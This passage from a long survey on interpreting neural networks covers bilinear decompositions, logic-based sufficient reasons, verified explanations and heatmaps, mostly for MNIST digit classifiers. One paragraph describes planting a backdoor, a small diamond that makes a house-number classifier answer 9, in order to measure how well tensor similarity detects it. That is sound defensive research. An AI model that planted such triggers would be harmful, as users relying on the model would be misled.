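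Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network computed its answers almost entirely with its embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores for each possible input. They did not find the rule, and in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* they argued that finding it would be intractable because the network had not learned it. The network seemed to classify a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs in its training data. Casper thought the argument was good enough to declare the challenge solved, with the qualification that they had not found the rule he asked for.

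He concludes that if networks usually interpolate and do not discover programs, they usually contain no neat algorithm to find. He therefore expects very limited progress from attempts to understand realistic networks thoroughly. The textbook's digit network may also have learned something closer to a smooth blend of its 50,000 training images than to a procedure.

Another analyst later argued that Casper's transformer does contain a coherent algorithm. If we lay out the pairs as a grid with one row for each x, each row has one of six simple colour patterns, such as all one class, or one class up to a cut-off and then the other. Four units, deliberately chosen from the 1,024 in one layer, were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. One of them pushes whole rows towards a class, and the other three push from the left or right end of a row towards a cut-off. The network puts many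 of the cut-offs in slightly the wrong place, which may be where it interpolates. Both accounts may be right, although they describe the same network very differently.

### Networks that come apart by algebra

Investigating the networks in Casper's challenges took data, a hint and some luck. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid most of this by training a different kind of network. The textbook's network applies the nonlinear function σ to every weighted sum, so the effect of one pixel depends on all the others in a complicated way. A bilinear network has no σ, and each hidden unit instead multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs.

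If w and v are the two lists of weights for one unit, and w·x stands for the weighted sum of the inputs x, the unit's output is

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ

Every term on the right is a product of two inputs with a fixed weight. A logit is a weighted sum of such units, so it is a sum of the same kind:

logit = Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ = xᵀQx

This is called a quadratic form, and Q is a table with one number for each pair of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ is the same as xⱼxᵢ, we can replace qᵢⱼ and qⱼᵢ with their average, which makes Q symmetric and leaves the logit unchanged. For any symmetric table there is a set of perpendicular patterns e₁, e₂ and so on, called eigenvectors, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue, such that

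logit = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The logit goes up when the input matches a pattern with a positive eigenvalue and down when it matches one with a negative eigenvalue. Each term involves only one pattern, so we can study the patterns one at a time, and adding up all the terms gives the logit exactly.

Take a unit with only two pixels and the weights w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). Its output is

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

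The table of products wᵢvⱼ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Replacing the two off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, with their average gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvectors are therefore the first pixel alone, with eigenvalue 1, and the second pixel alone, with eigenvalue −1. Ink in the first pixel raises the output, and ink in the second lowers it. This was hard to see from w and v because each involves both pixels. Weights can look uninformative even when the function they compute is simple, which weakens the argument from pictures of random-looking weights.

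The digit networks first multiply the pixels by another table of weights, but this step is linear, so each eigenvector still corresponds to a picture of 28 × 28 pixels. For most digits, the pictures for the leading eigenvectors are recognisable. The first two positive eigenvectors for a 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to its lower part. The negative ones are less intuitive, but they generally show features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where the horizontal stroke should be. For a 4, the first negative eigenvector marks a stroke that would turn the digit into a 9.

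These pictures explain some individual answers. One test image was a badly drawn 5 that matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network still classified it correctly because the negative patterns counted much less against 5 than against the other two. The network mistook another image, a 2 with a flat top and a steep slanting stroke, for a 7. The leading pattern for a 7 fits such strokes, whereas the patterns for a 2 have a more curved top and a more slanted stroke.

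A single picture doesn't reliably show a criterion, though. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), looked for the images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1. The top three were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 does not, so the two terms probably cancel for a 4. Each term is also squared, so an image that matches the negative of a pattern scores as highly as one that matches the pattern itself. One eigenvector can therefore represent 1s with two different slopes.

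Only a few eigenvectors per digit matter much for accuracy. When Pearce and colleagues kept ten for each digit, counting positive and negative together, and deleted the rest, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The later paper reports a loss of about 0.01% after keeping only a handful. It is less certain whether the bilinear design lowers accuracy. The networks in the earlier paper classified about 98% of validation images correctly, well above the textbook's 95%, but Pearce and colleagues do not compare them with an ordinary network trained in the same way on MNIST. They make that comparison for language models, where a bilinear network needed about 6% more training data than the current standard design to do equally well.

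Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits make a hundred pictures, or 78,400 grey values, more than three times as many numbers as the textbook's network has. The decomposition therefore gives a short description only if a phrase like "the top stroke of a 5" can replace each picture, and a person or a language model given the weights has to write those phrases. The papers call the pictures interpretable based on visual inspection. Neither includes a test in which people classify new images from a verbal description and their answers are compared with the network's.

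Better evidence that the eigenvectors describe something real comes from using them to predict how a network will fail. In networks trained without added noise, the leading eigenvectors put large values on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct a mask from the weights alone, confined to edge pixels that carry ink in fewer than 1% of images. When they added the mask to test images, the network misread them as the digit they had chosen more often than it did with scrambled masks. The mask exploited a criterion that no reader of handwriting would think of.

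The eigenvectors are also relevant to the argument from retraining. Networks of the same size trained from different random starts have different weights, but their leading eigenvectors are similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction. A description of one network's leading eigenvectors would therefore roughly fit the others. It would not explain why two networks classify a badly written digit differently, which may depend on the smaller terms or on the remaining differences in the large ones.

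Pearce and colleagues also returned to Casper's image challenge. Their method does not work on his convolutional network, so they trained a bilinear one on a version of the same task. They found a single large eigenvalue whose eigenvector was the target 1, without using any images or hints. The task suits the method unusually well, because the squared dot product of the eigenvector and the image, (e·x)², is large both for images that match the 1 and for images that match its negative. Even so, the network needed biases (added constants) to learn its threshold.

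Depth is the main obstacle to extending the method. In a network with several bilinear layers, every eigenvector in one layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the layer below, so their number grows exponentially with depth. In a two-layer digit network, Pearce and colleagues still made out a pattern in which sharp lines specific to a 6 count in favour of a 6, while a vague resemblance counts against it. They suspect this helps the network reject digits that only look like a 6. They do not expect a full decomposition to be useful for very large networks.

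### How to tell whether two networks compute the same thing

Anyone who proposes a simpler version of a network has to show that it computes the same function. Comparing weights does not work, because different weights can compute the same function. If we swap the two lists in the two-pixel example, so that w = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1), the output is still x₁² − x₂². But the cosine similarity between the old weights, (1, 1, 1, −1), and the new ones, (1, −1, 1, 1), is zero, which would normally suggest that they are unrelated. Comparing answers on test images is not enough either, because two networks can agree on every test image and differ on others.

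Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, offer an exact solution for bilinear networks and deeper networks built from similar multiplications. Such a network computes a polynomial in its inputs, and each polynomial has only one set of coefficients once we average them as we did for Q. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine between two networks' sets of coefficients, weighted to reflect how well the networks' outputs agree on average over random inputs. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. Both versions of the two-pixel unit give the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so their similarity is 1.

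They tested the measure on networks that read digits in photographs of house numbers. In one experiment they planted a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to a tenth of the training images and labelling those images 9. The trained network called 96% of images with the diamond a 9, but its accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the backdoor. To test how well a measure detects the backdoor, they took the average similarity between versions of the network that both had it or both lacked it, and subtracted the average similarity between versions with and without it. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a difference of 0.09, while tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when they looked only at the part of the network that computes the logit for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that comparison requires already knowing about the diamond.

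This could check a proposed simplification without relying on a sample of images, though it does not show what a network's criteria are. The check may be too strict for handwriting, because it counts disagreements on random noise that no reader would care about. It also does not apply to the textbook's network, or to most networks in use, because functions like σ are not polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that their experiments are better at detecting that a network has changed than at finding the components responsible.

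### Curves in a photograph classifier

The best-known attempt to rebuild part of a large image classifier by hand concerns the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network developed at Google that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. These are units in its middle layers that each respond to curves at a particular angle. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced the weights that lead to these units. Early layers detect short edges, and later ones combine these into lines and small arcs. A curve unit then adds up the lines and arcs that run along its curve and subtracts those that bend the opposite way. The wiring for one angle is roughly a rotated copy of the wiring for another, so one description covers all the curve units.

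They then wrote their own weights from this description, without training, and the resulting units responded to curves much as the trained ones did. Casper lists replacing a system with a simpler, reverse-engineered version as one of three good ways to test an interpretation, and the researchers did this for one part of a network. The result also counts against the claim that training never produces parts people can recognise. The Oxford slides' picture of edges that combine into curves is roughly right for this part of InceptionV1, although 3Blue1Brown did not find it in a small digit network. One possible reason is that InceptionV1 is convolutional, so its design uses which pixels are neighbours, whereas the digit network has to learn this from the images.

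Knowing how InceptionV1 detects curves does not tell us what makes it call a photograph a particular breed of dog, because that depends on thousands of other units. A single unit also often responds to several unrelated things, so describing units one by one does not give a clear account of the network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that many researchers have since moved from vision to transformers, and that most current work addresses parts of the problem without fully explaining any kind of network. The vision experiments in the 2026 paper on tensor similarity use networks with a single bilinear layer, which read about 81% of house-number digits correctly.

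Even very small networks can be hard to interpret. *AlgZoo* describes a collection of networks, published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, that remain uninterpreted. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, less than a fifteenth as many as the textbook's digit network.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes researchers' tests, a different explanation might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards in use. To find out how often explanations are identifiable, they trained networks small enough that they could check all, or nearly all, possible explanations.

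One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units. A person might compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These procedures have different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues listed every part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85 of these parts, called circuits. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates. For example, a unit might have the value 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If values above 0.3 count as "on", the unit computes OR, but if only values above 0.7 count, it computes AND. Anyone who states rules using thresholds on hidden units has to make the same choice. On average, a circuit had about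 536 consistent readings, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and searching the network for places that behave like their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the procedure and the corresponding units in the network, then checked whether the results matched. Both procedures passed perfectly, in 159 different placements, so the test that seemed most likely to decide between them could not do so.

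The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network in this size experiment had exactly one circuit explanation. Training one network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A digit network has to compute ten logits, so it may be somewhat more constrained than a network with a single task, but it also has far more units.

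Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, then split it into a front and a back part. The back part, with three layers of three units leading to one output, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any valid circuit in the front part, and the whole front part counts as one, so the complete network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

People who defend taking networks apart can reply that they do not need a unique explanation. If two explanations both predict what the network will do and let people control it, an engineer can use either. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different quantities but predict the same motions. ARC's standard is similarly practical. Under it, an explanation is an estimate of the network's average error, worked out from the network's structure, and is judged by whether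 it is more accurate than running the network on samples with the same amount of computing. Explanations can be ranked this way, though several could still tie.

Others would tighten the standards for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover everything in the network, including a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues study a network that solves a type of logic puzzle and propose axioms that an account must satisfy to count as a mechanistic interpretation. Stricter conditions like these should reduce the number of explanations, but they don't guarantee that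 only one will remain.

The solution to Casper's image challenge already meets part of the stricter standard. It assigned a role to all 200 units in the layer, including the 121 that supposedly do nothing, and causal scrubbing tested those assignments together. The XOR circuits passed a weaker test. They only had to work after everything else had been removed, which does not show that the intact network relies on them.

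The choice of description for a bilinear network is a convention. If no two eigenvalues are equal, a table Q has only one set of perpendicular eigenvectors, apart from their signs, but the same function also has other exact descriptions. "The sum of the pixels times their difference" and "the first pixel squared minus the second squared" are both true of the two-pixel unit, and only the requirement that patterns be perpendicular favours the second. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may make the patterns harder to interpret when many of them matter.

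The problem may also occur only in tiny networks with tiny tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but say that anyone who believes it should show why the problem would disappear in larger networks.

The objection is weaker against the search for criteria than against the search for mechanisms. In all 45,543 circuit explanations of the XOR network, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. That is the network's criterion, and a person can apply it without knowing which gates are inside. Thousands of circuits in a digit network might likewise all implement one criterion about strokes and gaps. But people knew the criterion for XOR before they examined the network, and they do not have one for a 3. To assemble one from descriptions of the parts, they will have to check that a different choice of parts leads to the same criterion.

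## The view that logic and algebra give exact criteria

To explain a network by its parts, a researcher has to choose the parts, and even the tiny XOR networks allowed thousands of choices. Researchers in logic and algebra avoid that choice by studying the function from images to answers. They look for statements about it such as "any image with ink in these three places gets the answer 0". The network's formulas and parameters fully determine the function, so each such statement is either true or false, and in principle someone can prove which. A proved statement has no exceptions, which no one can claim for a label on a hidden unit.

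### One linear formula for each region

Many networks replace σ with the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves a positive weighted sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose the textbook's 30 hidden units worked this way. On any given image, some units are on, meaning that their sums are positive, and the others are off. Let D be a 30 × 30 table with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and 0 everywhere else. The hidden units are then h = D(W₁x + b₁), and the ten logits are

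W₂h + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

As long as no unit switches on or off, D stays the same and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Images with the same D form a region. Within a region, the network only compares ten weighted sums, so its rule is the same kind as Budd's, but with 784 pixels instead of his two counts.

The problem is the number of regions. Each unit divides the space of images with one flat boundary, where its sum is 0. With 784 dimensions and only 30 boundaries, every combination of units being on or off occurs somewhere, unless one unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others'. That makes 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 regions, although some may lie outside the range of real pixel values. Each region needs 10 × 785 = 7,850 numbers, so the full list would contain more than eight trillion numbers, while the network has only 23,860 parameters. A network with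 two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units can have up to 2⁸⁰ regions, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Nearly all of that list would describe images that nobody will ever write, since the 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 regions. A large number of regions is also no evidence against a short description. For example, max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) is the difference in darkness between two pixels, whichever is darker. Fifteen separate pairs of pixels would use all 30 units and produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 regions, each with its own formula, but the whole function just adds up how much the two pixels in each pair differ.

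### Sufficient reasons

Even a single linear formula involves all 784 pixels. Logicians ask instead which pixels are enough to settle an answer. Write f(x) for the network's answer to image x. A set S of pixels is a sufficient reason for that answer if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that agrees with x on all the pixels in S

The set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when we remove any one of its pixels.

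Suppose a classifier takes three pixels, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1,1,0), the first two pixels are a sufficient reason for the output, because (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) both give 1. The first pixel alone is not sufficient, because (1,0,0) gives 0. That example also shows that the first and third pixels together are not sufficient, and (0,1,0) shows the same for the second and third. So (1,1,0) has exactly one minimal sufficient reason. The input (1,1,1) has three, since any two of its pixels are enough, and the definition provides no basis for calling one of them the real reason.

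Sufficient reasons apply to single images, but collecting every minimal reason for the output 1 gives an exact rule for all images. Here it is a rule that a person can apply: the classifier outputs 1 exactly when pixels 1 and 2 are both 1, or pixels 1 and 3, or pixels 2 and 3.

The list of minimal sufficient reasons can be very long even for a simple function. A majority vote of 101 pixels needs 51 of them to be 1, and there are about 2 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 51 pixels from 101. Each choice is a minimal sufficient reason, although "more than half the pixels are 1" describes the same function. Rules about individual pixels cannot express counting compactly, so a criterion that adds up many weak cues looks far more complicated in this form than it is.

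### A digit network turned into a logical circuit

Exact logic becomes practical when every unit in a network is either 0 or 1. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, built such networks by reducing the images to pure black and white and giving each unit an abrupt step in place of σ. Each unit then computes a logical function, even though its weights are ordinary decimals. One of their examples outputs 1 if

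1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Either A or B is enough if C is 0, but the unit needs both if C is 1. This is the majority vote again, taken over A, B and the opposite of C. The pattern was hard to see in the decimals.

Their program converts each unit into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and connects these circuits in the same way as the units. It then rewrites the whole circuit so that no two inputs of an AND gate depend on the same pixel, and no two inputs of an OR gate are ever 1 together. The program can then count the images that get a certain answer by multiplying at the AND gates and adding at the OR gates, without going through the 2²⁵⁶ possible images one by one.

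The images came from USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits with 16 × 16 pixels, and each network distinguished only two digits. The network for 0s and 1s was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. For one test image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason was ink at three pixels. The network classifies any black-and-white image with ink at those pixels as a 0, and an eighth of all possible images have it. For a 1, the reason was ink at two pixels in the centre and three blank patches to the left and right.

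The three-pixel rule is short and exact, and anyone could apply it by looking at an image. It is the kind of criterion that, according to the premise, nobody has for a full digit classifier, but no reader would accept it. When Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels and filled in the rest so that the image looked like a 1, the network still answered 0. They concluded that the network had learned only which pixels best separated the two digits in the training images, not the conceptual difference between them.

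The circuit also reveals properties of the network as a whole. For most pixels, adding ink can change the answer in only one direction, and Shi and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's behaviour is still relatively simple. One block of pixels near the middle never affects the output, whatever the image, because only one filter takes input from those pixels and the output does not depend on that filter. Testing the network on sample images could suggest this but not prove it.

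Shi and colleagues then compared two networks that tell 1s from 2s. The networks had the same design but different random starts, and they were 98.18% and 96.93% accurate. To measure robustness, the program found the fewest pixel flips that would change a network's answer, averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ images. The average was 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second. On test images the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61. These are more relevant to handwriting, since most of the 2²⁵⁶ images look like noise. For this pair, the program measured exactly the kind of difference that the argument from retraining relies on, and the difference is much larger than one would expect from their accuracies.

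None of this applies directly to the textbook's network, which has grey pixels, smooth units and ten answers. Compiling even one unit can fail. When Shi and colleagues trained a single step unit on all 256 pixels and kept five digits of precision in its weights, the faster of their two methods ran out of memory in all ten trials. With two digits it succeeded, and the unit still classified 98.6% of the 0s and 1s correctly. A circuit with 5,900 nodes is also no easier to read than a table of weights, though a program can quickly answer the questions that a person thinks to ask about the circuit.

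### Explanations from a solver

For networks that take greyscale images, researchers check one statement at a time with a solver, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used a solver to explain individual answers from MNIST networks. They also relaxed the definition of a sufficient reason, so that each pixel outside S may change by at most ε, a fixed fraction of the range from white to black, rather than take any value.

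The method starts with every pixel fixed. For each pixel in turn, it uses the solver to check whether the answer could change if this pixel and all those already released moved by up to ε. If the solver proves it could not, the pixel is released. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation, and the solver's counterexample shows how changing it can produce a different answer. The final set is minimal, but a different order might have led to a smaller one. For a small MNIST network with ε at 5%, starting with the pixels that least affect the network's confidence gave explanations of 180.6 pixels on average, and each took about 175 seconds. A random order gave an average of 294.2 pixels.

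These explanations include much of the empty background. The explanation for an image of a 2 contained the ink of the bottom stroke, without which the network might answer 7, and blank pixels on the left and in the middle, where ink might change the answer to 0 or 3. Many people would describe a 2 by its strokes and not mention where there must be no ink, so the explanation reveals something they would miss about what the answer depends on. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other MNIST networks, though the explanations for convolutional networks were less scattered.

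The proofs matter in practice. Anchors, an older method without guarantees, picks out segments of an image that should almost always be enough to determine the network's answer. Wu and colleagues took its explanations for 100 MNIST images and overlaid each with 1,000 other images. The network's answer stayed the same every time for only 37 of the 100 explanations. Heatmaps have no such guarantee either.

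Later work made the method faster. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test pixels in batches and use a better order. Their averages for MNIST, again with ε at 5%, were:

| Network | Method | Pixels in explanation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | 186.7 | 92.3 |
| Fully connected | Improved | 179.5 | 28.4 |
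| Convolutional | Original | 105.7 | 439.2 |
| Convolutional | Improved | 100.8 | 42.0 |

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) drop the order and use calculated bounds on the network's outputs to discard irrelevant pixels. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than the 2024 method on medium-sized and large networks.

An explanation of this kind is an exact statement about images, but it covers only one image and its near copies. For the fully connected network, it requires about 180 pixels to keep their precise grey values and the other 600 or so to stay within 5% of theirs. Almost no other handwritten digit will meet those conditions. The explanation's length also depends on ε. For one image of a 0, lowering ε to 1% made every pixel irrelevant and left the explanation empty, because no change that small could alter the answer.

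The size of an explanation still helps predict whether the network's answer is correct. In a fully connected network, explanations of correct answers contained 177 pixels on average, and explanations of wrong answers contained 399. Wu and colleagues combined size with the network's confidence and could tell right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time. Adding deliberately altered images to the training data reduced the average for correct answers to 128 pixels. So the size of an explanation depends partly on the network's training, and a network trained for robustness may have criteria that are easier to state.

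### Rules about hidden units

A rule could cover thousands of images if it referred to hidden units, each of which already combines many pixels. Feature-guided analysis, a method from 2023, searches for such rules. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, rewrote its unpublished code and tried it on MNIST. They recorded the values of a network's units on the training images and trained a decision tree to predict from these values whether an image showed a given feature, such as the digit 3. Each step in the tree compares one unit's value with a threshold, so every path through the tree is a rule. The researchers kept only paths with no exceptions in the training data, and for each feature they chose the path that covered the most images.

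One of their illustrations has the form

(N₂,₁₅ ≤ 0.68 ∧ N₂,₉ ≤ 0.34) → Present

Here N₂,₁₅ is the value of unit 15 in layer 2, and ∧ means "and". The feature is present if both units are at or below their thresholds. The real rules are longer, and the one for a 3 has 16 conditions, starting with N₃,₃ > 7.00 and ending with N₃,₂ > −1.02. Of the test images that met all 16 conditions, 99.69% were 3s, but the rule found only 67% of the 3s. Across all fourteen features, the rules had an average of 23.4 conditions, were right 99.63% of the time and found 60.3% of the images that had the feature. The rules for two other networks found an average of 76% and 82%, with equally few errors.

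Whether such a rule counts as a criterion depends on what its units measure. Nobody can look at an image and see whether N₃,₃ is above 7, and calculating it requires running most of the network. The readable part of the rule therefore relies on an unexplained measurement, as Budd's rule relied on the counting of crossings. Some of the rules may also be circular. In six of the ten rules for single digits, the first condition concerns the unit in layer 3 with the same number as the digit. From the description of the network, layer 3 seems to contain the ten logits. If so, the rule for a 3 begins by requiring a high score for 3, and its other published conditions limit the scores of other digits, which is close to the definition of the network's answer. The rules for 0, 6, 7 and 9 avoid this problem by using an earlier layer, but they each have between 22 and 33 conditions on units that nobody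 has interpreted.

The rules also leave out the network's mistakes, which a statement of its criteria would have to reproduce. Formica and colleagues removed the images the network misread before building the trees, and they counted a rule as right when it matched the true digit.

One of their findings does give some evidence of how the network groups digits. They searched for rules covering each combination of two, three or four digits. Unsurprisingly, a single rule covered 98% of the 0s and 6s in the training data. But another covered 94% of the 1s and 6s, while the best rule for 6s and 9s covered only 88%. Formica and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's reasoning does not follow ours. The pattern may also partly reflect how decision trees divide data, since each figure depends on the best single path.

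### Neural ideals

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, replace rules with equations. They record only whether each unit is on or off, so every image gets a code of 0s and 1s. The allowed codes for a class are those its images produce. The neural ideal of the class is the set of all polynomials that equal 0 on every allowed code, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A short list of polynomials can generate the whole set, much as a few axioms can generate many theorems.

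Their worked example is XOR, with inputs x₁ and x₂, a hidden unit x₃ that computes OR and another, x₄, that computes AND. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) should give 1, and their codes are (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0). Four polynomials generate the ideal:

1 − x₁ − x₂,  x₁x₂,  1 − x₃,  x₄

Setting each expression to 0 gives a readable condition: exactly one input is on, the two inputs are not both on, the OR unit is on, and the AND unit is off. The first condition implies the second, and it implies the other two once we know what the hidden units compute. The first equation, 1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0, is by itself the familiar criterion for XOR.

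The algebra adds much less on MNIST. Yerrapati and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units and describe how each digit's ideal would follow from its codes, but they print none of the ideals. Eighty units have 2⁸⁰ possible codes, and the roughly 6,000 training images of a 3 can produce at most 6,000 of them. Nearly every other code would count as forbidden only because no training image produced it. They prove that the ideal stops changing once the sample is large enough. This follows from the number of codes being finite, and the proof does not establish how many images are enough.

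The central theorem states that an image belongs to a class exactly when its code satisfies all the equations for that class. The proof assumes that two images with different answers never share a code. This holds for the XOR network, but it can fail with rectified linear units. Suppose a network has one pixel x and one hidden unit max(0, x), and it scores class A as x and class B as a constant 0.5. The answer is B when x = 0.2 and A when x = 0.8, but the unit is on in both cases, so the two images share a code. The code identifies only the region an image lies in, and the network can give different answers within one region.

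In the MNIST experiment, Yerrapati and colleagues make a picture for each hidden unit by averaging the training images that switch it on, then compare it with the average of the rest. From the final weights they report, for example, that one unit strongly supports the answer 3, that another counts against it, and that no digit depends on a single unit. These observations may be useful, but anyone could make them without the polynomials, by averaging images and reading weights.

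### What is provably hard

Some of these difficulties come from the problems themselves, not just from slow software. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, despite decades of trying. Shi and colleagues note that converting a single step unit into a logical diagram is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a unit ignores one of its inputs. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result for networks of rectified linear units, where checking the kind of statement their method relies on is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that family.

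*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain the answers of different types of model. For a single perceptron with inputs of 0 and 1, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy. An algorithm can rank the inputs by how strongly their current values support the answer, then keep the strongest until the rest can no longer change it. For a network with hidden layers, even checking whether a given set of inputs is sufficient is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether any set of at most k inputs is sufficient is probably harder, because there are many sets to check.

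Allowing a few exceptions does not seem to make the problem easier. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) studied sets of inputs that fix the answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the other inputs are random. For classifiers in the form of logical circuits, deciding whether a small set of this kind exists is, as far as anyone knows, harder in general than an NP-complete problem. They also proved that no fast method can usefully approximate the size of the smallest such set unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

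These theorems concern the worst case across models of any size, so they don't determine the time needed for one network with 30 hidden units. The proofs usually build a network that encodes a difficult logic puzzle, and there is no particular reason to expect training on handwriting to produce one. On a small fully connected MNIST network, the solver that Wu and colleagues used took an average of 0.013 seconds per check, with ε at 3%. The time needed does grow in practice, though, and a complete explanation on a convolutional network took 83 minutes with the same ε.

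Computational hardness is also a poor measure of whether a person can understand a model. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people often choose because they are easy to read. A faster method also would not shorten the reasons. Wu and colleagues suspect that their MNIST explanations are already close to the smallest possible, so for the fully connected network a perfect solver would mostly find the same 180 or so pixels faster.

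## The view that explaining single decisions is enough

When a bank's machine reads a 7 on a cheque as a 1, the customer wants to know why it misread that 7 and isn't asking for a full statement of the machine's criteria. Many researchers have likewise settled for explaining a network's answers one at a time, even if the network as a whole remains opaque.

*Clarifying Model Transparency* distinguishes interpretability, the extent to which a person can grasp how a model works in general, from explainability, the capacity to give reasons for a particular output, usually by running a separate method after training. Any interpretable model is therefore also explainable, but an explainable model need not be interpretable. The paper admits that many people use the two words interchangeably. Its MNIST network is only explainable. The paper takes its SHAP heatmap of a 7 to mean that the network gave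 this answer because of the horizontal bar and the diagonal stroke, and it calls reliance on such explanations "frequently a pragmatic approach".

The paper contains no measurements, though, and it lists as an open problem how to check whether an explanation matches what the network did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches, and much of the dispute about this view is over whether heatmaps are faithful.

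### Three ways to make a heatmap

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient. With s for the logit of the digit in question, pixel i gets the value ∂s/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the logit would change if that pixel became slightly darker. In the textbook's network this is

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) wⱼᵢ

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit j, vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the logit, and hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) is the slope of σ. The heatmap is therefore a weighted sum of thirty weight pictures, the kind in which Burrell found nothing she could name, so it would be surprising if it were much cleaner than they are. If the units are rectified linear instead, the heatmap consists of the pixel weights in the linear formula for the image's region.

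Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the logit itself. It starts at the output and works back towards the pixels, and at each step a unit shares out its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what each of them added to its weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖwⱼₖ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of input i. If a unit has relevance 6 and its sum is 3, with one pixel contributing 2 and another 1, the pixels receive relevances of 4 and 2. A version called ε-LRP adds a small constant to the denominator, because dividing by a sum close to zero can produce extremely large relevances.

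In a network of rectified linear units without biases, LRP gives each pixel its value multiplied by its gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites this result, which is easy to check for one hidden layer. A unit that is on has a value equal to its input sum z and adds vz to the logit s, where v is its outgoing weight, so its relevance is vz. Pixel i, connected to the unit by weight w, receives the fraction xᵢw/z of that, which is xᵢwv. Summing over all the units that are on gives xᵢ ∂s/∂xᵢ.

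Shapley values come from game theory, where the problem is to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the pixels in the set S keep their values and the others take a baseline value, such as white. With n pixels in total, the Shapley value of pixel i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

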